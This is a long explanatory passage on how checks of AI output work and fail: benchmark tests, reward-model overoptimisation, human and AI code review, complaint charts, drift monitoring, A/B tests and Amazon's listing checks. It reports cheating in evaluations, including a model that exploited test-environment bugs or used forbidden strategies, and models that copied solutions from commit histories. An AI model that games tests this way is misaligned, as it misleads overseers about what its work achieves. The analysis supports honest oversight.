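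Other researchers have counted only the patches that fail to do what the task requires. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches by an early system passed the tests but were wrong. In the other, 7.8% of the passing patches by three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, generated stronger tests for the same benchmark. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches by the top 30 agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

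Stronger tests can introduce the opposite error, however, by rejecting correct patches that differ from the original fix. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *TestJack*. In their software, an AI agent lists the task's requirements and writes a test for any that a patch seems to violate. The software keeps the test only if the reference solution passes it. If the patch fails that test, a second agent decides whether the task required the behaviour being tested.

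The software found violations in 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts by leading models. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 7.8% from the earlier study, and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older ones. DeepSWE supplied nearly two thirds of the attempts, so it largely determines the overall figure. These rates are less certain because language models, not experts, made the judgements.

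*Veritas* (2026) independently supports the result on DeepSWE. In 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks it audited, the checks gave full marks to a version of the reference solution with one piece removed. It also examined τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents partly by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. In 24 of 146 tasks, an agent that did nothing would pass that comparison. In another 33, the checks rejected doing nothing but accepted an answer that was only nearly right.

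### Optimising against a checker

A checker's error rates can get much worse once developers use its verdicts to improve the system it checks. The system can raise its pass rate by producing better outputs, or by producing outputs whose faults the checker doesn't detect.

Suppose the shop's AI system drafts 1,000 refund replies, of which 200 are bad. The checker catches 180 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 16 good ones, so it passes 804 drafts, of which 20 (2.5%) are bad. Engineers then retrain the system to pass more often. Of the 180 bad drafts the checker used to catch, half become good and half are still bad, but in ways the checker misses. The pass rate rises from 80% to 98%. The system has improved, since 89% of its drafts are now good instead of 80%. But 11% of the replies that go out are bad, more than four times the earlier share, and the checker no longer catches any bad drafts.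 Retrying a draft until it passes also selects for errors the checker misses, but it doesn't teach the system to make more of them.

AI developers train language models using reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a language model against a reward model affects the quality of its answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against one of the small ones, and tracked the scores from both. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell.

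One way of optimising was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score from the small model. The distance d that this moves the system from its original behaviour is given by d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The true score is highest at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then confirmed that it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

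The fall suggests that the small model was systematically wrong about the answers it scored highest. Ordinary random error would not produce this result. If the checker's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the top-scoring answer would partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise on average.

More human data allows more optimisation, but the gain grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles the logarithm, so the gain rises by only about 41%. They used a large model in place of people.

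Fixed tests have gaps that a system can exploit too. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

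| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. Even the lowest could be too high if some cheating went undetected. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Its evaluation doesn't establish why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats, though training against automated tests is a plausible cause.

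According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories, the records of past changes to a project's code.

### What a passed test proves

A passed test proves that the software gave the expected results on the tested inputs. It is good evidence about similar inputs if the system could not see, remember or exploit the test. It provides no evidence about requirements that the test leaves out, even if the pass rate is high.

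Deterministic checks are still the best choice where the rule and the requirement are the same. For example, a refund must not exceed the price paid, an identity check must come before a payment, and the lines of an invoice must add up to its total. An LLM judge would only add cost and errors to such checks. Fixed tests are much less reliable where many different outputs are correct, as with most patches, or where the rule is only a proxy for the requirement. A rule can check that a reply contains the required sentence about refund timing, but not that the customer will understand it.

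Repeatability also makes mistakes easier to correct. When somebody finds an error in a fixed test, a single change corrects it for all later outputs, and the company can run the corrected test on old ones. With an LLM judge, a new instruction may fix one verdict but change others unpredictably.

A company can look for such errors before relying on a test by running it on outputs with planted errors and on harmless rewrites, as it would with an LLM judge, and also on an empty output. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* also recommends investigating a test when several separately written programs agree with one another but not with the test. The test may still be right, since the programs can share a mistake, as in the N-version experiments.

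## Records of code review in working software projects

Passing the tests is rarely enough to show that a project should accept a change, so most software teams also ask someone to read it. The author submits the change as a pull request, where reviewers can see the altered lines, comment on them, ask for revisions or approve the change. Someone with permission then merges the change into the project or closes the request without merging it.

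Sites such as GitHub record every comment, approval and merge, with its date and the account responsible. Researchers can use these records to measure how human review changes in ordinary work when AI starts to write most of the code. But the records contain only what people wrote and clicked, so an approval given after an hour of reading can look the same as one given without looking at the code.

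### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

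The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase in number did not come simply from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

It is less clear how much of the increase AI caused. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they attributed a rise of about 1.46 times to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Using two stricter methods, they estimated the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. But reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

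The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
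| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

People still reviewed more pull requests than before, because there were many more of them. If the 89% also applied in early 2025, the number with a human review rose about 2.4-fold, while the number without one rose about ninefold.

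Review also became slower. Among pull requests by the same developer, in the same month and of similar size, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge, and 22% longer from start to finish. They attracted about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size does not capture, which could explain part of the delay. Still, the delay is consistent with interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), in which developers reported spending more time on review.

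Across the company, the time within which nine in ten pull requests were finished peaked near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through the slow queue for human review. Late in the period, the company had begun to send some through AI review and automatic approval instead. For pull requests on which a person commented, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. A manager who saw only the company-wide figure could easily have concluded, wrongly, that reviewers had caught up.

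This was one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on spending for AI tools and had a public target to meet. He et al. consider its productivity gains closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Its review problems may also be unusual, since a company that adopts AI more slowly has more time to hire or train reviewers.

### What flat revert rates show about quality

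If less human review had let more bad code through, some sign of it should appear after merging. One such sign would be more reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. In one study, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the study period. The number of reverts per developer grew an estimated 1.4-fold with AI use, compared with an estimated 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

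The revert rate is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-written changes had been breaking the product often and visibly, engineers would have had to undo many more of them. The merge rate is much weaker evidence, because a pull request may be merged either because it is good or because the reviewer is lenient.

An engineer reverts a change only after noticing a problem, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious defect and engineers revert one in eight of those, or 0.5% of all changes. If the defect rate doubles to 8% but engineers revert only one in 16 defective changes, the revert rate is still 0.5%. This could happen if fewer people understood the code well enough to trace faults, or if AI made repairs so easy to write that engineers rarely reverted changes.

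There is some sign of the second possibility, since bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones. The growth could be good news if AI gave developers time to clear a backlog.

He and colleagues measured how many of a developer's pull requests were reverts, not how many of that developer's changes were later reverted. If one engineer's AI-written change breaks the product and a colleague reverts it, the revert counts under the colleague's name. The company-wide rate avoids this problem, but it can't show whether engineers reverted AI-written changes more often than other changes.

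The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix their own work soon after merging it. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository within seven days of an AI-labelled change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so most of the difference seems to reflect busier developers. But the measure could miss a substantial rise in defects, because about 45% of all changes were followed by a bug fix from the same developer within a week, and the data did not show whether the fix touched the same files.

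He et al. acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes do not capture incidents, long-hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

### Public projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them and only AI reviewers for another 7,625. Together these make up 84.1% of the total (the paper gives 84.0%), leaving about 16% with recorded human participation.

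Of the reviewed pull requests, 31.09% had both human and AI reviewers, as the paper's table shows. The paper's text gives 40.34%, which is wrong because the three kinds of review would then add up to 109%. The error probably came from writing the count, 4,034, as a percentage.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded human participation, compared with 69.2% of those written by people. This comparison doesn't support the idea that people neglect AI-written code in particular. In the remaining projects, the rate for agents' pull requests works out to about 90%, so the high overall figure of 84% comes largely from projects with no human-written pull requests to compare.

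The figure may also include code that someone looked at, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if a person had approved it. By the same rule, about 79% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company would have lacked human participation by the end, although people reviewed 68% of them. The person who gave an agent its task may also have read the result before submitting it, which leaves no trace on GitHub. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners' willingness to review AI-written code depended partly on evidence that someone had already validated it.

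Among reviewed pull requests in the shared projects, 25% of those written by humans had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those written by agents. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written work. A person can tell an agent to try again without reading its code, so a project that counts every human comment as oversight will overestimate how much oversight it has.

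For *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected merged pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author had submitted a review within eight weeks, with or without comments. In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of pull requests with traces of AI use and 78.8% of the rest. The median gap over the study period was 8.1 percentage points.

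That gap disappeared when the researchers calculated a rate for each project and weighted it by the number of core contributors, which changed the June figures to 78.1% and 78.2%. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two projects each merge 1,000 pull requests. One uses AI for 100 of them and the other for 600. The first reviews 90% of its pull requests and the second 50%, whether or not AI wrote the code. Across both projects combined, people have reviewed 56% of the AI-written pull requests and 78% of the others.

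The pooled figure is the right measure of how much AI-written code goes unread. The weighted figure is better for judging whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently. Both it and Duma and colleagues' comparison within projects indicate that reviewers mostly do not. However, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, and some coding tools leave no traces. Their comparison group must therefore contain a good deal of AI-written code, which would hide part of any real difference.

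The three sets of records use different definitions, so their headline numbers are not directly comparable:

| Records | What counts as human review | Latest share with human review |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, one company | Any review, including a silent approval | 68% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, merged changes in 224 organisations | Any review by someone other than the author within eight weeks | 71% with traces of AI, 79% without |
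| Duma and colleagues, agents' pull requests | At least one human comment | 16% |

Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which usually requires automation. People reviewed 48% of these accounts' pull requests in March 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged work rose from about 5% to 15%. Over the same period, the share of all merged pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 77% to 68%. Without the 42 accounts, it fell only from 78% to 77%, so these accounts explain most of the decline. The researchers did not classify what the accounts submitted, and some of it may be routine updates that need little scrutiny.

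Among ordinary contributors, human review comments per 1,000 changed lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46% for the others. Over about the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor nearly tripled. Reviewers may have read less carefully, but the code may also have been more verbose or needed fewer corrections.

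### How often developers adopt what AI reviewers suggest

Code review records show how many pull requests AI reviewers looked at, but they show much less about how good the reviews were. Many researchers measure review quality by adoption, the share of suggestions that end up in the code.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. They extracted comments in which a reviewer proposed specific replacement code. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the code's author then changed the line to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the project merged the result. Code authors adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers.

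Developers adopted roughly 14,600 suggestions from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people, but they had to read far more AI suggestions to get there. There were about five unadopted suggestions for each adopted one from the AI reviewers, compared with less than one from people. Most teams adopt AI reviewers because they are short of time, though a team with plenty of time to sort through comments might reasonably accept the extra reading.

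Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions to which somebody had replied:

| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was incorrect or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already handled the issue | 16.4% |
| The developer claimed to have fixed it, but no matching change was found | 11.2% |
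| The developer preferred a different style or design | 10.2% |
| Deferred or unclear | 9.5% |

In about a quarter of these cases, the AI reviewer had found something worth fixing even though its suggestion counted as a failure. The sample may not represent the rest, because more than 85% of conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, and there is no record of why those developers said nothing. They may have ignored the comment or fixed the problem without replying.

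*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and co-authors, 2026) reports that much of what AI reviewers write is noise. The researchers studied pull requests written by coding agents. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers also calculated a signal ratio for 98 pull requests in the first group that projects had closed without merging. This ratio is the share of comments that raise an important problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. It was 30% or lower for 59 of the 98 (60.2%).

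The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but their evidence can't establish this. They did not calculate the ratio for the 127 merged pull requests in the same group, which might have had just as much noise. The lower merge rate may also have a simpler explanation. When maintainers have no interest in a change, they neither review nor merge it, so only the AI reviewer's comments remain.

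The ratio is a rough measure. The researchers found candidate comments by searching for keywords and then checked the matches, so a useful comment without a keyword would count as noise. A pull request with a single comment can score only 0% or 100%, which partly explains why the highest scores went to pull requests with very few comments. The most common reviewer, appearing in 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner, which does a narrower job than a general AI reviewer. The result is a reasonable warning that AI reviewers can waste developers' time, but the 60.2% is not a reliable estimate of how often they are wrong.

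Companies that sell AI reviewers report much better results. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a 2025 report by one of them, Qodo, based on a survey of 609 developers. In it, 81% of people who used AI review said quality had improved, and 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was switched on. The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because people may stop commenting when the AI has dealt with every problem or when they assume it has.

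OpenAI and Anthropic both sell tools that review code, and they use AI to write most of their own code. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, both companies publish how often staff intervene while an agent is working, but a low rate could mean either that the agent did well or that nobody checked its work. There is little outside evidence on the companies' AI reviewers. Zhong and colleagues compared samples from seven AI reviewers and found that code changes followed 22.5% of the conversations started by Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 31.2% for AI reviewers overall. The seven did not include OpenAI's reviewer.

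### Why adoption is not correctness

Adoption rate is an unreliable measure of how well an AI reviewer finds defects, because authors can ignore correct suggestions and adopt wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 suggestions, of which 60 identify real defects. Authors apply 15 of those as written, fix 30 in their own way, and abandon the pull requests containing the other 15. The adoption rate is 15%, although 60% of the suggestions were right. Another reviewer finds no defects, but its adoption rate is 70% because authors accept 70 of its 100 suggestions to rename variables and tidy comments.

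The gap in adoption between AI and human reviewers' suggestions in Zhong and colleagues' data may partly reflect authority. A human reviewer can usually refuse to approve a pull request until its author responds. In Chowdhury and Ferdous's data, AI reviewers working alone left comments but never approved a pull request or formally requested changes. Authors could therefore ignore them without consequences, so some gap would be likely even if the suggestions were equally good. Human reviewers were also more selective, proposing replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers.

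Adoption can also overstate the quality of review comments. A programmer in a hurry may accept a plausible suggestion without checking it, and the suggestion counts as a success even if it introduces a bug. The problem is worse when the code's author is an AI agent, because an agent told to resolve every comment may adopt nearly all of them. Adoption then measures whether one model complies with another. Zhong and colleagues found that the reviewer and the author were the same agent in 872 of the 928 conversations where an AI reviewer commented on an agent's code, and agreement between two runs of the same agent is little evidence that a comment was right.

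Adoption, like precision, is measured only on the suggestions a reviewer makes, so even a perfect record of which suggestions were correct would leave out the defects the reviewer did not mention. In the test with known defects, for example, most of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it missed most of the bugs.

### Defects that nobody recorded

Researchers can measure misses by comparing AI reviews with human ones. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) collected 1,962 concerns raised in reviews of 468 pull requests to instruction files for AI agents. It then ran three AI reviewers, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on reconstructions of the same pull requests. Two people judged whether each AI review had raised each concern, and had to quote the passage if it had. This is a better test than adoption because it counts the concerns that an AI reviewer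 fails to raise. But the 1,962 concerns don't include defects that the original reviewers overlooked, so the test doesn't measure whether AI reviewers find those.

Every record in this kind of research omits the defects that nobody found. Suppose a month's changes contain 100 defects. Reviewers catch 60, users report 25 after release, and 15 stay hidden. If reviewers instead have twice as much to read, they might catch only 30 of the 100. If users find the same proportion of what remains, they report about 44, and about 26 stay hidden. The review record then contains half as many defects as before, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the code. The extra user reports are the only warning, and they may arrive months later, mixed with reports about older changes.

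More review activity also does not show how many defects were missed. An AI reviewer on 84% of pull requests produces many comments, but none will be about a defect that the coding agent, the AI reviewer and a hurried person all overlook. That defect may be discovered when something fails or when an attacker finds it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding instead of counting their reviews. Independent auditors would choose a recent piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without using AI. A failure would pause further development and any release that depended on the work. If a team understood only three quarters of its work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it understood 95%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has tried the scheme yet, and people who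 understand their code can still write bugs.

To estimate how many defects go unnoticed, a company would need experts to re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no person had read. Comparing the changes that people reviewed with those they didn't would be misleading if the company sends its riskiest changes to people. It could avoid this by choosing at random which lower-risk changes skip human review. Even then, it would need about 2,200 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between defect rates of 5% and 7%. At half an hour per change, examining both groups would take about 2,200 hours of expert time.

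## Aggregate analytics and live experiments in deployed systems

When a bad output gets past every checker and reviewer, the customer who receives it may still complain, return a product or ask for a human. A single complaint is weak evidence, since some people complain about correct answers. But a company with thousands of customers can count these events daily and look for changes.

Companies usually track the complaint rate (the share of outputs that lead to a complaint), the correction rate (the share that somebody later changes, such as refunds that staff reverse), and the escalation rate (the share of cases that go to a person). All of these rates are ambiguous. For example, escalations may fall because the AI system answers more questions correctly, or because customers can no longer find the button to reach a person.

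### A control chart for complaints

Suppose a shop's AI system sends 10,000 replies a day, and 2% of them normally lead to a complaint. A control chart plots the rate each day between two limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal rate p:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 2% and n at 10,000, the limits are about 1.6% and 2.4%, or 158 and 242 complaints. If nothing has changed, a day's count will fall outside them by chance about once a year.

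Now an update introduces a fault that gives ten customers a day the wrong refund. Even if all ten complain, the complaint rate rises only to 2.1%, well inside the limits. Chance will push the day's complaints past 242 on roughly one day in 80, so on average about 800 customers get a wrong refund before the first alarm. A manager who sees only one alarm may well ignore it.

Pooling days narrows the limits because n grows. Over 30 days the limits are about 1.92% and 2.08%, so a rate of 2.1% will usually fall outside them. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) does better by keeping a running total. Each day the shop adds the number of complaints minus 207, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes 70. The total tends to fall by seven on a normal day and rise by three on a day with the fault.

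Segmenting the data helps even more if the fault is concentrated. If it affects only refunds for damaged goods, which account for 200 of the 10,000 replies, complaints in that segment jump from about four a day to 14. The ordinary formula puts the upper limit just below ten, but with 50 segments of this size, that limit would produce a false alarm every two or three days. Raising it to 14 cuts false alarms to about one a year.

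| What the shop monitors | Average time to detect the fault | False alarms about increases |
|---|---|---|
| Daily total | 80 days | One in about two years |
| Weekly total | 7 weeks | One in about 13 years |
| 30-day total | 5 weeks | One in more than 50 years |
| Running total (CUSUM) | 19 days | One in two to three years |
| 50 segments, daily | 2 days | One a year |

A real complaint rate doesn't stay at 2% for 50 years, and it can change over a single Christmas season. If the normal rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the original limits will produce a false alarm about one day in 12. The shop then has to widen them to about 1.3% and 2.7%, which makes small faults even harder to detect. Pooling doesn't help with slow changes either, because a 0.1-point rise over a month could come from a fault or from a new range of fragile glassware.

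Segmenting works only if the shop's segments match the fault. If the fault affects customers of one delivery company but the shop segments by type of request, the ten extra complaints may be spread thinly over all 50 charts.

The table's figures also hold only if every harmed customer complains. If only one in five does, the CUSUM takes about ten months to detect the fault and the segmented chart takes well over a year. If customers don't notice that their refund is a few dollars short, no chart of complaints will detect it. A chart also counts a complaint about a slow reply the same as one about a dangerous instruction, so a company should have people read the severe complaints one by one, even when the complaint rate looks normal.

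### Drift in the inputs and in the checker

A company need not wait for complaints. It can also monitor drift, meaning a change over time in the kinds of requests its AI system gets or the kinds of outputs it produces. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of cases in each category now (a) with the share in a reference period (b):

PSI = sum over categories of (a − b) × ln(a/b).

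By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 counts as stable. Suppose the share of requests in German rises from 2% to 6% and the rest are in English. The index is 0.046, which would not trigger an alert even though the German share has tripled.

That could matter a lot if the checker is worse in German. Satyadharma, Sheikholeslami and colleagues at Amazon found in *Auto prompting without training labels* (2025) that two versions of the Mixtral model caught 53% and 69% of wrong values in English product listings but only 22% and 29% in German ones. The German listings came from a separate test set and may have been harder, and Mixtral is an old model. Still, a company that serves customers in several languages should test and chart its checker separately in each.

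Drift measures can also produce false alarms, because inputs can change without making the outputs worse. For example, a sudden rise in questions about snow boots in November needs no investigation.

The checker's own behaviour can also change over time. At the earlier company with a million outputs a day, suppose the supplier updates the model behind the checker and its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. The flagged share would rise slightly more than if the true error rate had doubled, and a chart of flags wouldn't show which had happened. The company can find out by running the checker every day on the same few thousand stored outputs, since any change in those verdicts must come from the checker.

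### Scoring every customer-service conversation

Contact centres traditionally review only a few per cent of conversations, and vendors now offer to score all of them with a language model. Scoring every conversation makes it easier to detect differences between groups. Suppose a company's AI agent has 4,000 conversations a month in each of two departments, and 2% are bad in electronics and 4% in furniture. A manual sample of 2%, or 80 conversations per department, would contain one or two bad ones from electronics and about three from furniture, too few to support a conclusion. A model that catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of good ones would flag about 150 in electronics and 221 in furniture, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

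But this comparison is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both departments. Suppose furniture conversations are longer and more confusing, so the judge's false-alarm rate there is 4%. Even if furniture's true error rate were 2%, the same as in electronics, the judge would flag about 229 of its conversations. The company would probably spend months trying to fix a department that was no worse than electronics. Scoring more conversations would not reveal the mistake.

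Vendors' coverage figures are not evidence that the scores are right. The judges in Singh and colleagues' test of voice agents disagreed widely with people about safety, which gives some reason to doubt such scores. A buyer still needs the judge's error rates on the buyer's own conversations, and a separate score for each requirement. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce writing, names two requirements for customer-service replies, which must be faithful to the available facts and offer an appropriate resolution.

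### What an A/B test measures

Complaint rates and drift measures can show that something changed, but they rarely establish the cause. A company can establish the cause with an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns some customers to the current version of a system and others to a new one, then compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the new version.

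Comparisons without random assignment are much weaker evidence. Amazon's *Going beyond AI assistants* reports that advertisers who used its AI-generated images submitted 88% more campaigns than those who did not. Advertisers chose whether to use the tool, and the ones who run many campaigns had the most reason to try it, so the images may have caused little of the difference.

Amazon Science's *Evaluating the helpfulness of AI-enhanced catalogue data* describes two drawbacks of A/B tests: some customers have to wait for improvements, and engineers have to maintain two systems at once. Amazon therefore trains a statistical model on past experiments to predict which groups of products will benefit from a change. Where it can't run an experiment, it builds a "synthetic twin" that mirrors the past sales of a group of products, and attributes any later gap between the twin's sales and the group's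 to the change. It checked this second method against A/B tests for selected uses. The method can still go wrong if something else, such as a competitor's price rise, affects only the changed products.

Some vendors claim that an LLM judge can predict the winner of an A/B test without running it. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which appears to come from one such vendor, gives an unusually candid account of the evidence. The new page won most of the A/B tests in published collections, so a judge that always picks the new page scores about 75% to 85% on them. The paper's own held-out test of its best method was inconclusive.

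### Amazon's product listings

Amazon combines automated checks and live experiments to supervise AI-written product listings. Thomke, Eisenhauer and Sahni described the system in a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, *Addressing Gen AI's Quality-Control Problem*. Sahni is an engineer on Amazon's catalogue team, and Amazon Science credits Eisenhauer in its account of the experiments, so the article is largely an insider account.

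According to *Catalog AI*, a teaching notebook on Eisenhauer's site that summarises the article, most of the AI's outputs were unreliable at first and only a small fraction improved sales. The notebook gives no percentage for either. Its charts of rising revenue come from a simulation with a built-in sales boost of 75%, so they are not evidence about Amazon.

Amazon's technical posts describe several overlapping systems. One check uses statistics from the product catalogue. Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings* explains that a value shared by many similar products is more likely to be right, so "Bluetooth" is a better entry for wireless headphones than "BT 5.1". Amazon acknowledges that the rarer value may sometimes be more useful, as with "440 stainless steel" rather than "stainless steel" for a surgical instrument. To address this, it instructs its language model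 to match the level of detail in a list of candidate values.

A second model then checks the listings the first one generates. According to *Going beyond AI assistants*, listings that fail are generated again. Repeated attempts could eventually let an error past the checker. One model misread the "capacity" of a knife block as its dimensions instead of its number of slots. For personalised product titles, Amazon uses an evaluator model that flags a title if it is too generic or leaves out features that matter to the customer, but a false title could pass both tests.

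*How the Amazon.com Catalog Team built self-learning generative AI at scale*, by Arici, Sahni and four colleagues, describes the escalation step. Several small models extract facts about a product and criticise one another's answers. If they agree, the system stores the result directly. Otherwise, a larger supervisor model investigates, using evidence such as customer reviews, reasons for returns and the seller's history. It then writes a general lesson, which the system adds to the small models' instructions for similar products. Sellers' edits and appeals, and customers' returns and bad reviews, also feed into these lessons.

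Amazon says error rates fell continuously, but it publishes no figures. It recommends using falling disagreement between the models as the main sign that the system is learning. This is risky because models also disagree less when they share more errors. If the supervisor wrote a mistaken lesson that misled all the small models, they could agree on more errors, which the system would store without further checks.

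Amazon also recommends that experts audit the list of lessons instead of a sample of outputs, since the list stays about the same size even as the catalogue grows. Auditing the list might well catch a mistaken lesson, but it would not catch a sound lesson that the models misapply, so a company that copies this design should also keep a random sample of the answers on which the models agreed.

It is unclear how much human review remains. *Catalog AI* says human review was not the solution, while *Going beyond AI assistants* calls human feedback central. Amazon's experts do the initial evaluation, and sellers accept or edit the drafts. More than 900,000 sellers have used the tool, and they accepted nearly 80% of drafts with minimal edits. This figure reflects how much sellers correct the drafts and, like developers' adoption of AI review comments, does not measure accuracy. Sellers know their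 products well, but one with 500 listings may not read every line.

Satyadharma and colleagues' test is better evidence of accuracy, at least for a checker that compares a listing's structured values with its free text. Experts labelled 13,725 values and found 1,577 wrong. With instructions written by a language model for each product type, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 90% of the wrong values, and 92% of its flags were right. With a plain prompt, it caught 69%, and 66% of its flags were right. The instructions resolve ambiguities such as the "base material" of a walking stick, which refers to the material of the part that touches the ground, not the wood of the shaft.

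Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In a part of the catalogue where only 1% of values were wrong, slightly under half of the flags would be right. The experts' labels were also only guaranteed to be 98% accurate, so up to about 275 of them could be wrong, and the checker's results differed from only about 277. A more basic limit is that the plain prompt follows the paper's definition of the task, which counts a value as correct if nothing in the listing contradicts it. If a seller writes "genuine leather" in both the value and the rest of the listing, this kind of checker has no basis for flagging the claim, even if it is false.

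After these checks, Amazon shows the new content to some shoppers and compares their behaviour with that of other shoppers. When few changes help, many apparent winners are due to chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 50 increase sales. If its tests detect 80% of the real improvements, and 2.5% of the rest appear to win by chance, it gets 40 real winners and about 24 false ones. Using all 64 as examples of good writing would train the AI system partly on noise. Retesting the winners first would remove most of the false ones.

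### Advertisements that did well while one in ten was wrong

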